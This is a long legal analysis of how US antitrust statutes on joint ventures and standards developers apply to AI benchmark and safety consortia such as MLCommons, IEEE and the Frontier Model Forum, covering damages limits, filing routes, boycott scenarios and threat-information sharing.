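Suppose a standards developer with a valid notification adopts a voluntary standard for evaluating AI models. Three of the developer's members, which build models and rent out computing capacity, agree outside the organization's meetings not to rent to any firm that ignores the standard. A smaller AI company loses its computing contracts, sues the three members and the standards developer, and proves that the agreement violated section 1 of the Sherman Act and cost the company $100 million.

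The members face a trebled award of $300 million because they agreed with each other not to deal with such firms. Section 1 would not apply if each had made that decision independently. The limit on damages does not protect them, since they are not standards developers and refusing to rent out computers is not standards development activity.

The member companies are jointly and severally liable, so the plaintiff can collect the whole $300 million from any one of them or divide it among them in any way, but cannot collect $300 million from each. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that antitrust defendants have no right of contribution, so a company that pays the whole award cannot make the others reimburse it. A member that supplied a tenth of the cloud capacity could have to pay the full $300 million.

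What the standards developer owes depends on its part in the scheme. These figures leave out interest and legal fees:

| What the standards developer did | Its maximum liability | The three members' joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the standard but did not join the agreement | $0 | $300 million |
| Joined the agreement, but only through notified standards work | $100 million | $300 million |
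| Joined the agreement and helped enforce the refusal to deal | $300 million | $300 million |

The columns overlap, so the plaintiff cannot add them together. It can collect no more than $300 million in total.

The first outcome resembles the one in NSS Labs, where the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no facts suggesting that the standards body AMTSO had joined the alleged boycott.

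For the second outcome, suppose a committee chair helps the three members by issuing an interpretation that the smaller company's testing method fails the standard. Under the boiler code case, the organization could be liable for the chair's conduct. If the interpretation qualifies as standards development activity and falls within the notification, the organization would owe single damages, which would still be the plaintiff's whole $100 million loss rather than a quarter of it.

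In the third outcome, the organization tells its members which firms to cut off and checks that they have done so. It would have trouble describing this as writing, interpreting or maintaining a standard. If it can't, it loses the limit on damages, and the plaintiff could collect the full $300 million from it.

### Settlements and the last defendant

Joint liability gives each member a reason to settle before the others. Courts treble an antitrust award and then subtract settlements. Suppose three members are liable for a $100 million loss, which trebles to $300 million. If the first settles for $20 million, the other two face $280 million. If the second then settles for $30 million, the last faces $250 million, two and a half times the entire loss.

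Title II of the same statute, Public Law 108-237, relaxes joint liability for a different group, companies that report a criminal antitrust conspiracy to the Justice Department under its leniency program. If such a company also cooperates with the victims, it owes only the actual damages attributable to its own business. The other conspirators remain jointly liable for treble damages, minus what the cooperating company has paid.

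The Act does not give a standards developer a comparable reduction to its own share, or explain how to credit the developer's payment against the members' liability. If the developer paid $100 million in the second outcome, the members should owe the remaining $200 million, since the plaintiff can recover only $300 million in total. A court would have to reach that result from general principles.

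Sensenbrenner and Conyers acknowledged that limiting a leniency applicant's liability could increase what the other defendants end up paying. Limiting a standards developer's liability can likewise increase what its members pay. In the second outcome, the plaintiff could have collected the full $300 million from a wealthy standards organization without the Act, but under the Act at least $200 million has to come from the members.

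### The rule of reason without the Act

Symantec and ESET, both members of AMTSO, argued that the court should extend AMTSO's protection under section 4302 to them as members, even if the section did not cover them on its face. Judge Freeman dismissed the per se claims on other grounds and did not decide the question. The request would have been difficult to grant, because the definition of a standards development organization excludes participants and section 108 preserves the existing test for their conduct.

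Members can often get rule-of-reason treatment under ordinary case law instead, as they did in the Analogix decision. Judge Freeman also relied on an appeals court's rule that per se treatment is inappropriate when a defendant plausibly argues that a practice makes a market more efficient and competitive. Another judge in her district used that reasoning in 2011 to reject per se claims over eBay's policy on coin auctions.

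Section 108 preserves precedents that favor members as well as those that don't, so a plaintiff cannot argue that Congress subjected members to the per se rule by omitting them from section 4302.

Membership alone does not make a company liable. A plaintiff has to show a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", a phrase Freeman quoted from an earlier decision. NSS Labs could not show this for ESET, which had voted against the standard and apparently had not served on the working group that wrote it. NSS Labs' lawyer suggested that ESET had wanted a stricter standard, but the complaint did not allege this.

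The cloud agreement would be harder to defend because it goes beyond the standard. Freeman discussed a 1941 case in which makers of original dress designs and textiles agreed to boycott retailers that dealt with makers of copies. In a 1959 case, a store persuaded appliance manufacturers and distributors either to refuse to sell to a competing store or to charge it discriminatory prices. The Supreme Court applied the per se rule in both cases.

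Each boycott harmed a competitor of someone behind it, but NSS Labs did not compete with any of the companies it sued. The smaller AI company in the example does compete with the three members, and it needs computing capacity. If the three also controlled most of the available capacity, a court would have good reason to consider the per se rule. The members could argue that the boycott made AI safer, but they would have to persuade the court without relying on section 4302.

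### Why Congress excluded members

Congress found that standards developers do not stand to benefit from antitrust violations, but their members can gain sales if a standard keeps out a competitor. Congress also found that developers have limited resources to defend themselves, but member companies often have more money. In its 2003 report, the House Judiciary Committee described the bill as excluding anticompetitive activity for a for-profit entity that stands to benefit financially from taking part.

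At the House Judiciary Committee hearing, James Shannon of the National Fire Protection Association likewise contrasted the competing companies with nonprofit organizations that have no profit or other motive to break the law. Robinson and Zuk go further, describing the Act as applying to organizations with no commercial interest in a standard's technical specifications. This fairly describes Congress's reasoning, but the statutory definition does not require an organization to lack such an interest.

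In the Congressional Record for April 2, 2004, Senator Orrin Hatch said the bill would not immunize participants who used standard setting for anticompetitive purposes. Senator Herb Kohl said it would not limit damages "available to" a member company. He probably meant damages against a member company, because the limit applies to a member that sues its own standards developer, as it does to any other plaintiff.

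The exclusion also partly answers Justice Powell's complaint that ASME faced a larger bill than the companies responsible for the scheme against Hydrolevel. The Act leaves the heavier liability with the companies. A victim can still seek treble damages from them, so a company that expects to profit from abusing a standard has to consider that cost.

### The objection from the companies' side

Venable (2004) reported "significant criticism" of the Act's failure to protect participants. Ten days after the signing, the law firm Morrison & Foerster predicted in *President Bush Signs New Law Affording Certain Antitrust Protections to Standards Development* (2004) that the Act would have little effect on most standards work, partly because it did nothing to limit participants' liability.

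The objection is reasonable in the case of an honest company. A competitor that dislikes a standard may sue the company even if its engineers followed every procedure and the standard is useful. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the company might well win. But it could still settle a weak claim to avoid the threat of treble damages, with no right of contribution from other defendants. The standards organization's notification does not reduce this risk for the company, so an AI company's lawyer would have to consider it when deciding whether to let engineers join a working group.

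Morrison & Foerster supported its broader warning about standards work with three disputes over participants' conduct. The FTC had accused the memory designer Rambus of concealing patents from a standards body, but an administrative judge had ruled for Rambus after a 54-day trial. The FTC had also accused the oil company Unocal of misleading California regulators who were writing a gasoline standard. In the third dispute, Rambus was suing four chip manufacturers, alleging they had conspired to keep its designs from becoming the industry standard.

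These disputes show that legal trouble over standards often involves companies rather than the organizations they belong to, but they are weaker evidence that members need single damages. The FTC sought orders restricting the use of patents, so a limit on private damages would not have helped Rambus or Unocal in those cases. All three disputes also involved alleged deception or conspiracy by companies with something to gain, which was Congress's reason for excluding member companies from the limit on damages. Morrison & Foerster gave no example of a company that had avoided standards work because of treble damages.

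The profit motive can't be the whole explanation, however. The Department of Justice noted when the Act became law that companies in notified joint ventures get single damages even though they hope to profit from the work. The difference may exist because a research venture mainly governs what its own parties do together, while a standard can shut out companies that never agreed to it. Congress also placed more restrictions on what the parties to a joint venture may agree about production and marketing. An AI consortium whose members want single damages for themselves therefore has a reason to file as a joint venture, if its work fits that definition.

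## How MLCommons and IEEE have filed

MLCommons has filed as a joint venture under the 1993 Act since 2020. IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, has filed as a standards developer since 2004, and its recent filings include AI programs.

The contents page of the Federal Register (2026) for June 22 lists both kinds of notification under a single heading for changes under the 1993 Act. The eleven Antitrust Division notices there include those of IEEE, the materials standards body ASTM, and the Rust Foundation, which supports a programming language. The text of a notice shows which route the filer chose, because a joint venture reports who has joined or left, while a standards developer reports which standards it has started or revised.

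### The joint-venture route

Section 4301(a)(6) of the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* defines a joint venture as a group of activities by two or more persons for any of these purposes:

- theoretical analysis, experiments or the systematic study of observable facts;
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques;
- turning scientific or technical findings into experimental applications, including the testing of models, prototypes and equipment;
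- producing a product, process or service;
- testing connected with the venture's own production;
- collecting, exchanging and analyzing research or production information.

A venture may combine these purposes, run its own facilities, apply for patents and license the results. It does not need openness, balance or an appeals process. The definition would cover even a few rivals that did their research in private and kept the results to themselves.

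Any party can file for the whole venture within 90 days of the written agreement that forms it. The filer must identify the parties and describe the venture's nature and objectives. If the venture plans to produce something, the filer must also give the nationality of each party and of anyone who controls a party. A standards developer has a new 90-day deadline for each new standard, but a venture has one deadline for its first filing, however many projects follow.

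The venture must report every change in its membership within 90 days "in order to maintain" the limit on damages. The Act leaves open whether a missed report removes that protection from only the new member or from every member. A plaintiff would argue that every member loses it, because the duty to report falls on the venture as a whole. Either way, the rule of reason would still apply.

In return, joint venture status protects the parties themselves. Section 4302 applies the rule of reason to "any person" making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture. Section 4303 limits damages for conduct within the scope of the venture's notification and does not restrict that limit to one kind of defendant. Suppose the companies in a benchmark group unlawfully rig a speed test against a small chip maker, costing it $10 million. If the group is a joint venture and its notification covers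 the rigging, the companies owe $10 million plus interest and legal fees. If the group is instead a standards developer, the group itself could owe that amount, but the companies could owe $30 million.

### What MLCommons told the agencies

MLCommons filed its first notification on September 15, 2020, and the Department of Justice published the notice two weeks later. MLCommons named 46 members, of which 41 were companies, four were universities and one was an individual. About half of the companies designed chips, including Intel, NVIDIA and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. The list also included Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Alibaba and Baidu, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

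In broad terms, MLCommons said it would advance the science of machine learning and increase the technology's positive impact on society. It would conduct or sponsor joint research "in connection with the measurement and validation of machine learning", publish the results of "the Joint Venture", provide other resources to scientists and the public, and take on any other activities its board approved. The words "standard", "benchmark" and "safety" do not appear in the description.

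The clause about doing whatever the board later approves probably adds little protection, because a venture has to disclose its nature and objectives, and the clause discloses neither. If the board approved a scheme for members to buy chips together, a court would be unlikely to find that the 2020 notification covered it.

A plaintiff might also question whether MLCommons filed on time, since MLPerf, the suite of speed benchmarks it grew out of, began in 2018, two years before the filing. But the 90-day period runs from a written agreement to form the venture, so informal work on MLPerf would not have started it, though a signed agreement from 2018 might have.

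MLCommons's later filings report changes in membership. In October 2022, according to the Department of Justice, two people joined and two of the founding companies left. The filing of August 5, 2025 added 23 parties, 15 of them individuals. For a filing of January 29, 2026, the Department of Justice lists 18 new parties. Thirteen were individuals, and the five companies included the server maker Inventec and a firm called Alignment Guard Laboratories. Two companies withdrew. In all three filings, MLCommons reported no change in the planned activity of its "group research project".

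Frequent filing is a sensible response to the membership rule. MLCommons filed on December 2, 2024, then on February 26, May 16, August 5 and October 30, 2025, and then on January 29, 2026. The intervals were 86, 79, 81, 86 and 91 days. A consortium that files at least every 90 days can't report a new member late if each filing is complete. The last interval was one day too long to guarantee this, but a report would be late only if a member joined on October 30 and was left out of that day's filing.

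MLCommons has 90 days to notify the agencies each time a new member joins. Gimlet Labs (2026), a company that runs AI models across chips from different manufacturers, announced on June 29 that it had joined. If it joined that day, MLCommons had until September 27 to notify the agencies. MLCommons also has to report individual volunteers who become members, so admitting them creates paperwork that a closed group of ten companies would avoid.

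### Whether AILuminate fits the 2020 description

MLCommons' home page, *Better AI for Everyone*, lists a safety benchmark called AILuminate and a working group on AI risk and reliability. AILuminate, which MLCommons released in December 2024, tests how a chat model responds to prompts that invite harmful answers, such as help with a violent crime, and grades the model on a scale from poor to excellent. According to the Department of Justice, MLCommons again reported no change in its planned activity in its filing of February 26, 2025. It apparently considers safety testing part of the activity it disclosed in its 2020 notification.

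The statute supports that view well. Collecting a model's answers to thousands of prompts and scoring them is a systematic study of observable facts, and comparing the scores is an analysis of research information. The 2020 description covers publishing the results as well as "measurement", which it does not limit to speed. But MLCommons should not rely on the statute's reference to the "testing of models", because Congress put those words beside prototypes and equipment, in a clause about experimental applications, and probably was not thinking of commercial software.

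A developer with a poor grade would argue that MLCommons had stopped studying machine learning and started judging its members' competitors. It could add that nobody reading the 2020 notice would have expected a public safety grade. It could also point out that the statute covers testing in connection with production only for what the venture itself produces, and MLCommons does not produce the models it grades. MLCommons could answer that the statute does not limit systematic study or the exchange of research information in this way.

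MLCommons probably wins that argument for the benchmark itself. The case would be harder if MLCommons charged developers for official grades, because a plaintiff could call that the production of a service. The 2020 notice does not mention production. It gives the members' locations but does not identify who controls the members.

A supplementary notification describing AILuminate would remove most of the doubt. The Act lets a venture file a supplement whenever it is "appropriate" to extend the limit on damages, and sets no deadline for new activities. But the supplement would help only if it took effect before a developer sued. A developer that helps design the benchmark without joining MLCommons should not rely on the notification, because MLCommons has not disclosed that developer as a party.

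### An agreement to withhold models with low grades

If MLCommons's members went further and agreed not to release any model that scored below "good" on AILuminate, the agreement would fall under at least two of the eight kinds of conduct that section 4301(b) excludes from the definition of a joint venture. It would restrict how the parties market and provide their own products, and it would restrict the sale or licensing of products the venture did not develop.

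The table applies the exclusions to this agreement and to others that members might consider.

| What the members agree to do | Paragraph of 4301(b) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold models with low grades | (2) and (3) | Excluded |
| Stop producing such models | (6) | Excluded |
| Take turns releasing models, or divide up customers | (4) | Excluded |
| Print the AILuminate grade in all advertising | (2) | Excluded |
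| Tell one another their planned release dates | (1) | Excluded unless the venture reasonably requires it |
| Tell one another how much computing power they will use to build their next models | (5) | Excluded unless the venture reasonably requires it |
| Submit every new model for grading, without delaying its release | (8) | Excluded unless the venture reasonably requires it |

Paragraph (2) excludes from the Act any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" the marketing of a party's products. The main exceptions are for distributing the venture's own output among the parties and for licensing the intellectual property it develops. There is no exception for safety or for restrictions that the venture reasonably needs. MLCommons could therefore license its test prompts, but a joint promise by its members to display their safety grades would fall outside the Act, even if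 it helped buyers.

MLCommons could argue that requiring members to submit models for grading is reasonably necessary to its research, because it can hardly study how models behave without access to them. That argument would be weaker if members had to submit models that the working group had no plans to study.

An exclusion does not make an agreement illegal, but it leaves the agreement subject to ordinary antitrust law. The members could still argue that withholding dangerous models benefits buyers, but they would risk treble damages if they lost. Switching to the standards-developer route would not help them, because that route does not protect a standards developer's participants.

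### Could MLCommons be a standards developer too?

The Act lets an organization use both routes. If MLCommons has the five attributes of a standards developer, it can ask for the rule of reason without filing anything more. To limit its liability to single damages as a standards developer, it would need to file a notification as one. The deadline for that has passed for the first version of AILuminate, but a new benchmark would have its own deadline.

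MLCommons' best evidence is of its openness. It tells the government in each notice that membership remains open, and it admits universities and individuals as well as companies. According to Gimlet Labs' announcement, MLCommons is supported by more than 125 members and affiliates. The announcement's description of MLPerf as the "industry-standard" benchmark suite does not help MLCommons' case, because Circular A-119 describes industry standards as developed outside the full consensus process.

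Balance is less certain. Of the 46 founding members, 41 were companies. Many individuals have joined since then, including 28 of the 41 parties added in the August 2025 and January 2026 filings. Under ANSI's approach, however, a volunteer who works for a chip company counts with the chip companies. A company could also add to its influence by encouraging its employees to join as individuals, much as the steel conduit makers recruited members to the National Fire Protection Association. For ANSI's limits, the makeup of each working group also matters more than the full membership list.

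The interests also differ between benchmarks. Chip designers and the businesses that buy their hardware have opposing interests in a speed test. For AILuminate, the main groups are the companies that build models, the businesses that use them, independent evaluators, and people a harmful answer could hurt. A working group balanced for one benchmark might be lopsided for the other.

MLCommons's joint-venture filings can't show that it has due process, an appeals process or consensus, because the form doesn't cover how a body votes or handles objections. Those procedures matter a great deal for a benchmark like MLPerf, whose working group chooses the AI model and dataset for each test and decides which changes to the model a company may make. Any of these choices can favor one chip design. To qualify as a standards development organization, MLCommons would need a written procedure for objecting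 to such decisions and appealing them.

Meeting all these requirements could expose MLCommons's members to treble damages. A plaintiff suing NVIDIA over MLPerf could argue that MLCommons's procedures make it a standards developer, that a benchmark is a standard, and that section 4303(e), which preserves treble damages against commercial participants, therefore overrides the joint-venture limit on damages. The plaintiff could add that Congress would have had no reason to pass the 2004 Act if writing standards already counted as a joint venture.

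MLCommons's members have the better argument. In 2004 Congress added a second route without narrowing the definition of a joint venture. Section 108 of the 2004 Act preserves the antitrust treatment that participants had under existing law, which already included the protection for joint ventures. Consortia were using the older route before 2004. The Advanced Media Workflow Association, which develops specifications for television and film production, filed in March 2000 and was still updating its notification in 2020. The agencies publish these notifications without approving them, so this history does not prove that every such filing was valid. There is so little case law on the Act that the members can't be sure a court would agree with them.

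MLCommons could reduce the risk by developing and testing AILuminate as research, then offering the method to an established standards developer such as IEEE for adoption. Its members would keep the joint-venture limit for the research. But if a member company's employee then sat on IEEE's committee, the company would again face its ordinary exposure for that part of the work.

### IEEE's filings as a standards developer

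IEEE filed its first notification on September 17, 2004, three days before the deadline for bodies with work already under way. In February 2005 the Department of Justice published an update in which IEEE reported 22 new standards and amendments to 13 existing ones. IEEE has filed similar updates for two decades, with growing numbers of standards and amendments.

A filing of October 15, 2024 shows that IEEE used the procedure for standards development organizations. According to the Department of Justice, IEEE disclosed the name and principal place of business "of the standards development organization" and the nature and scope of its standards work, including 59 new standards. Section 4305(a)(2) requires these disclosures but not a list of members.

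The filing of December 17, 2025 is larger, with 100 new standards and 26 under revision, according to the Department of Justice. The notice does not list them but refers readers to IEEE web pages dated November 4 and December 10, 2025. If IEEE approved the projects on those dates, it notified the agencies 43 and 7 days later, well within the 90-day limit, unless work on some of them began earlier.

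IEEE's notice names two AI programs: a training course on responsible procurement of AI and a professional certification under CertifAIEd, IEEE's certification program for AI ethics. PolicyRisk's *IEEE Quietly Adds 100 Standards, Antitrust Lawyers Nod* (2026) summarizes a further filing, dated April 8, 2026, that lists another 100 new standards, 22 revisions and a course on ethics in the design of AI systems.

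The Act may not cover all of this. Its definition of standards development activity does not mention training. IEEE described the programs as associated with its published standards and "supporting their promulgation". That description fits a course poorly, because promulgating a standard ordinarily means issuing it, and IEEE had already issued these. Certification has a firmer basis as conformity assessment, but professional certification assesses a person, so IEEE would have to show that a voluntary consensus standard sets the requirements that the person meets.

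IEEE also notified the agencies of what it calls pre-standards activities, under a program named Industry Connections. The Act protects work done "for the purpose of" developing a standard. A group that studies a problem and then drafts a standard should satisfy this, but one that publishes a report and disbands has a weaker claim. Much work on AI safety is at this early stage, when researchers do not yet agree on what to measure. The joint-venture route fits such work better because research is one of its listed purposes.

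IEEE's April notification protects IEEE, not the companies that take part in its work, although PolicyRisk describes it as intended to protect those companies. The same website's *MLCommons Adds Worldwide Tech Pals, Bids Some Farewell* (2026) says that the MLCommons members' filing keeps a limit on liability in place, which is correct for a joint venture. The two filings are easy to confuse because their stated purposes in the Federal Register are almost the same.

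### Other standards bodies

The National Fire Protection Association uses the same route as IEEE. The Department of Justice reports that, in a filing of February 3, 2026, the association disclosed additions or changes to its "standards development activities".

However, an organization's name does not reliably indicate how it files. The Blockchain Security Standards Council reports its membership, as a joint venture does. According to PolicyRisk's summary of a 2026 notice, the company P2P.org joined the council, the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken left, and the council's research plans stayed the same. A group of companies that writes AI security standards could file the same way. It would gain protection for its members and would not have to prove balance, but it would have to keep its members' own products, prices and release decisions out of the agreement.

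Neither route puts the filer under continuing government supervision, as Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* notes in comparing the 1993 Act with other exemptions. The main differences are these:

| | Joint venture | Standards developer |
|---|---|---|
| Example | MLCommons | IEEE |
| Who qualifies | Two or more persons cooperating on research, testing or production | An organization whose procedures have the five attributes |
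| First filing due | 90 days after the written agreement to form the venture | 90 days after work on a standard begins |
| What it discloses | Its parties, nature and objectives | Its name, place of business and documents showing its standards work |
| What it must keep current | Membership, within 90 days of a change, and any new activities it wants covered | New or significantly changed standards work |
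| Single damages for member companies | Yes, for notified work | No, if they are likely to benefit directly from the standard |
| Agreements on members' own output or marketing | Expressly excluded | Not expressly excluded for the organization, but members have no protection |

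## Whether the Frontier Model Forum could qualify

MLCommons and IEEE have each chosen a route under the Act, but the Frontier Model Forum has apparently chosen neither. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta had joined by March 2025. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: identifying best practices and supporting standards development, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and helping industry, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum focuses on large-scale dangers, mainly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

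### Six members and a members' board

The Forum is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers trade associations. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. In a 2024 version of *Our mission*, the Forum also promised a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field, but the current version does not mention one.

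Only a company at or near the front of the field can join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Membership*, as it stood in September 2024, required an applicant to show that it could develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. For this purpose, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. An applicant also had to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, support outside safety research, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The applicant's safety reviews had to be able to delay or suspend a release, though each company decided for itself when to do so.

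The Frontier Model Forum mainly produces reports. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists six that the Forum issued between July 2024 and June 2025, on subjects such as testing models before release and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Forum draws on experts from its members and elsewhere, and publishes the results "following careful review".

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers only vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats such as attempts at unauthorized access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for the nine safety and security purposes listed in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier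 AI Risks* (2026), such as building evaluations and improving safeguards. By February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

### No known notification

A web search found no notification in the Forum's name, only notices for other organizations such as ASTM. The search did not cover the Federal Register's database, and a notice could also appear under the name of a project. Still, when the Forum describes its legal protections for information sharing, it mentions antitrust compliance in general but not a filing.

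If there is no filing, the Forum and its members would all face treble damages for a violation. They may also have missed the deadline to file, which was 90 days after signing if the sharing agreement created a joint venture. The members announced the agreement on March 28, 2025, so that period ended no later than June 26. A written agreement for a new project could start another 90 days, but a court might not let a re-signed copy of the old agreement do the same.

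### Reports that describe current practice

A standards developer has to work on voluntary consensus standards, and most of the Forum's reports don't appear to be such standards. The Forum's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* describes the group's report on testing for dangerous capabilities as "a snapshot of current practices". The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) likewise outlines current approaches and leaves open how companies should set a baseline for measuring risk. If a report describes several companies' methods without choosing one, other companies have no standard to conform to.

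The Forum's taxonomies of risks and of safety evaluations have a better claim. Their subject matter could qualify, because Circular A-119 counts classifications as standards, but the way the Forum produced them may not. In comments to the White House science office, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) described its work as developing "industry best practices" with the expertise of its members and the wider scientific community. Under the circular, that suggests industry standards rather than consensus standards, regardless of the expertise involved.

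### Who gets a vote

The Forum fails the openness requirement most clearly. An independent evaluator whose business depends on how companies test their models and a hospital that buys those models both have a direct and material interest in the work, but neither can join. Smaller developers are in the same position. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that the Forum has no startups among its members and does not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Outside experts can contribute to a report, but the Forum describes no way for them to vote on it.

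The Forum would also struggle to show balance, because all six members develop frontier models. ANSI would normally limit developers to a third of the votes on a safety standard. The Forum would not satisfy Baron and Larouche's more flexible approach either, because that approach still gives users and evaluators a voice.

The Forum's public documents also describe no public drafts, no duty to answer objections and no appeals process. Its internal rules may give members some of these rights, but that would not be enough, because an evaluator cannot use an appeals process that is open only to the companies it evaluates.

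### The best argument for qualification

The Forum would probably do better to rely on its work with other standards bodies than on its own reports. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), submitted to a House subcommittee, states that the Forum "pioneered novel risk management practices and standards for frontier AI" and contributed to standards efforts elsewhere. One of the projects it cites is a risk management standard at the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits.

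A body that only coordinates standards can qualify, so the Forum could argue that it helps coordinate the INCITS standard and uses INCITS's procedures. It could add that the Act does not require accreditation and leaves most of the five attributes undefined.

A serious weakness in the argument is that INCITS controls those procedures. The more the Forum stresses its role in the project, the more it looks like one of "the parties participating in" INCITS, and the definition excludes those parties. A court would also ask what the Forum did under its own rules. On the public evidence, those rules leave the decisions to six competitors, and a court would probably hold that the Forum is not a standards developer.

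### What reform would cost

The Forum could meet the Act's requirements without opening its membership. The requirements apply to the process for writing a standard, so the Forum could set up a separate committee with written rules, invite outsiders to sit on it, publish drafts, answer objections and create an independent appeals panel. Outsiders should not have to pay membership fees to vote.

The Forum's six member companies would lose control of the result. If each had its own seat on a committee that writes safety standards, ANSI's one-third limit would require at least 18 seats, with the other 12 going to at least two other groups, such as users and evaluators. If everyone votes and approval takes two-thirds, the members from those groups could pass a standard that all six companies oppose. Sharing fewer seats would not help the companies, because the proportions would stay the same.

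The work would also slow down. The Forum issued its six framework reports in less than 11 months. If each had needed 60 days for public comment, 30 for a ballot and 30 for appeals, it would have taken four months longer, even with no second draft. The delay matters more in AI than it does for boilers, because a test could stop being useful before a committee finished it. Meserole testified that many public tests of models' hacking ability were close to saturation, meaning that so many models score highly that the results no longer show which are more capable.

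Confidentiality may be the hardest problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes guidance and test data that members developed for biology and cybersecurity prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum plans to share some of its tools privately because publishing them could help attackers, but a standards developer must disclose the essential contents of a standard to the people it affects. The Forum would also have to renegotiate its sharing agreement or keep what members learn under it from committee members outside the Forum.

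If the members gave up control of the drafting, the Act would protect only the Forum, not the members themselves. Antitrust protection alone is therefore a poor reason for the companies to reform the Forum. A better reason would be to get customers and governments to trust its standards.

### Leaving the standard to INCITS

The Forum's ideas can become a voluntary consensus standard through the INCITS project without any of these changes. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models. Meserole endorsed the project in the announcement, and ANSI named him moderator of a July conference session on it, with speakers from Microsoft, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of California,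 Berkeley.

If the Forum offers a draft, INCITS can revise it, hold the votes and hear any appeals under its existing procedures, so the Forum does not have to create its own. But the Forum's members lose as much control as they would on a reformed committee, and INCITS may be no faster. They also cannot submit anything they need to keep secret.

Companies that sit on INCITS's committee could still face treble damages. The Forum's own exposure as a participant is less clear. It sells no AI models, so it could deny that it is in a line of business likely to benefit directly from the standard. A plaintiff would answer that the Forum is the agent of the six model developers that fund and govern it. Section 4303(e) preserves treble damages against the agents of companies that benefit, so sending the Forum's staff instead of its members' engineers may not lower the risk.

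### Filing as a joint venture

The joint-venture route suits the Forum much better for work that has to stay private, because it requires no open process and protects the members as well as the Forum. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security. A project of that kind, with named parties and a written plan, is close to what Congress intended to cover in 1984. Sharing vulnerabilities could also qualify, as an exchange of research information.

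The Forum would have little paperwork to file, because it has added two companies since its launch. MLCommons, by comparison, has to report dozens of new members a year. The Forum would have more to report if it carried out its plan to try sharing information with outside companies, because it would need to disclose them as parties.

Just Security argues that this route will generally be unavailable for work on AI security. Researchers who discover a danger affecting several companies' models may need to warn their counterparts quickly, and formal contracts often do not suit such work. According to the article, the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact each other directly. The problem is worse for startups, which have less money for legal review.

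The Forum is a partial counterexample because its members already have a contract, so notification need not delay them. They can share a jailbreak the same day and file afterwards, within the deadline. One notification can cover every later exchange within its scope.

But the Forum took about a year, working with its members' experts and lawyers, to define what they could share. Two startups that discover a common weakness can't wait that long. Even a Forum member's researcher may need a lawyer to decide whether an unfamiliar problem fits one of the agreement's three categories. Just Security is therefore right about spontaneous contact between companies, but it overstates the difficulty for a standing program. Its writers also have a stake in the question because they work through the Law Reform Institute, which supports a bill to protect this kind of collaboration and advised the bill's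 sponsors.

### Sharing threats and countering distillation

Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. It has many legitimate uses, but Meserole warned Congress about companies that do it on an industrial scale and in violation of the provider's terms of service. The copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. In further testimony quoted by Just Security, Meserole estimated that US models had once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to between four and six months.

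No single company has all the information needed to stop distillation. Companies could compare suspicious accounts, the networks those accounts connect from, their patterns of behavior, and coded fingerprints of the prompts they send. But according to the testimony in Just Security, the Forum's members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" under antitrust law even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

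This is good evidence of how cautious the members' lawyers are, but it does not show that a court would find such a discussion illegal. Becoming a standards developer would not reduce the legal risk of the discussion much either. The Act could protect a committee's work on a standard format for reporting distillation attempts, but sending the reports is a separate activity.

The table compares the two routes for the Forum's present work and for some things its members might want to do. The middle column assumes the Forum has made all the reforms described above. Even then, only the Forum itself would be protected.

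| Activity | Reformed standards developer | Notified joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a test method or safety guideline | Covered | Probably covered as research |
| Certifying models against that standard | Covered | Doubtful |
| Funding safety research | Not covered | Covered |
| Sharing jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities | Only if needed to write a particular standard | Probably covered |
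| Comparing account data to identify distillation | Not covered | Arguable |
| Agreeing to block suspected distillers | Not covered | Excluded |
| Agreeing to delay a model's release | No protection for the companies | Excluded |

Sharing account data is a borderline activity for a joint venture. Members that compare this data could call their work an analysis of research information, since they would be studying how attackers extract a model's abilities. A plaintiff could argue that the same records are information about customer sales, which competitors may exchange only if the venture reasonably requires it. The members would have a stronger position if they shared technical signs of an attack but not what each customer buys or pays.

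Blocking is riskier because it determines who can buy. If each company reviews the evidence and closes accounts on its own, section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply because there is no agreement. But if the companies agree to refuse the same customers, they restrict the sale of their own products, which the definition of a joint venture excludes. A customer they wrongly identified as a distiller could lose access to every leading model at once and sue for treble damages.

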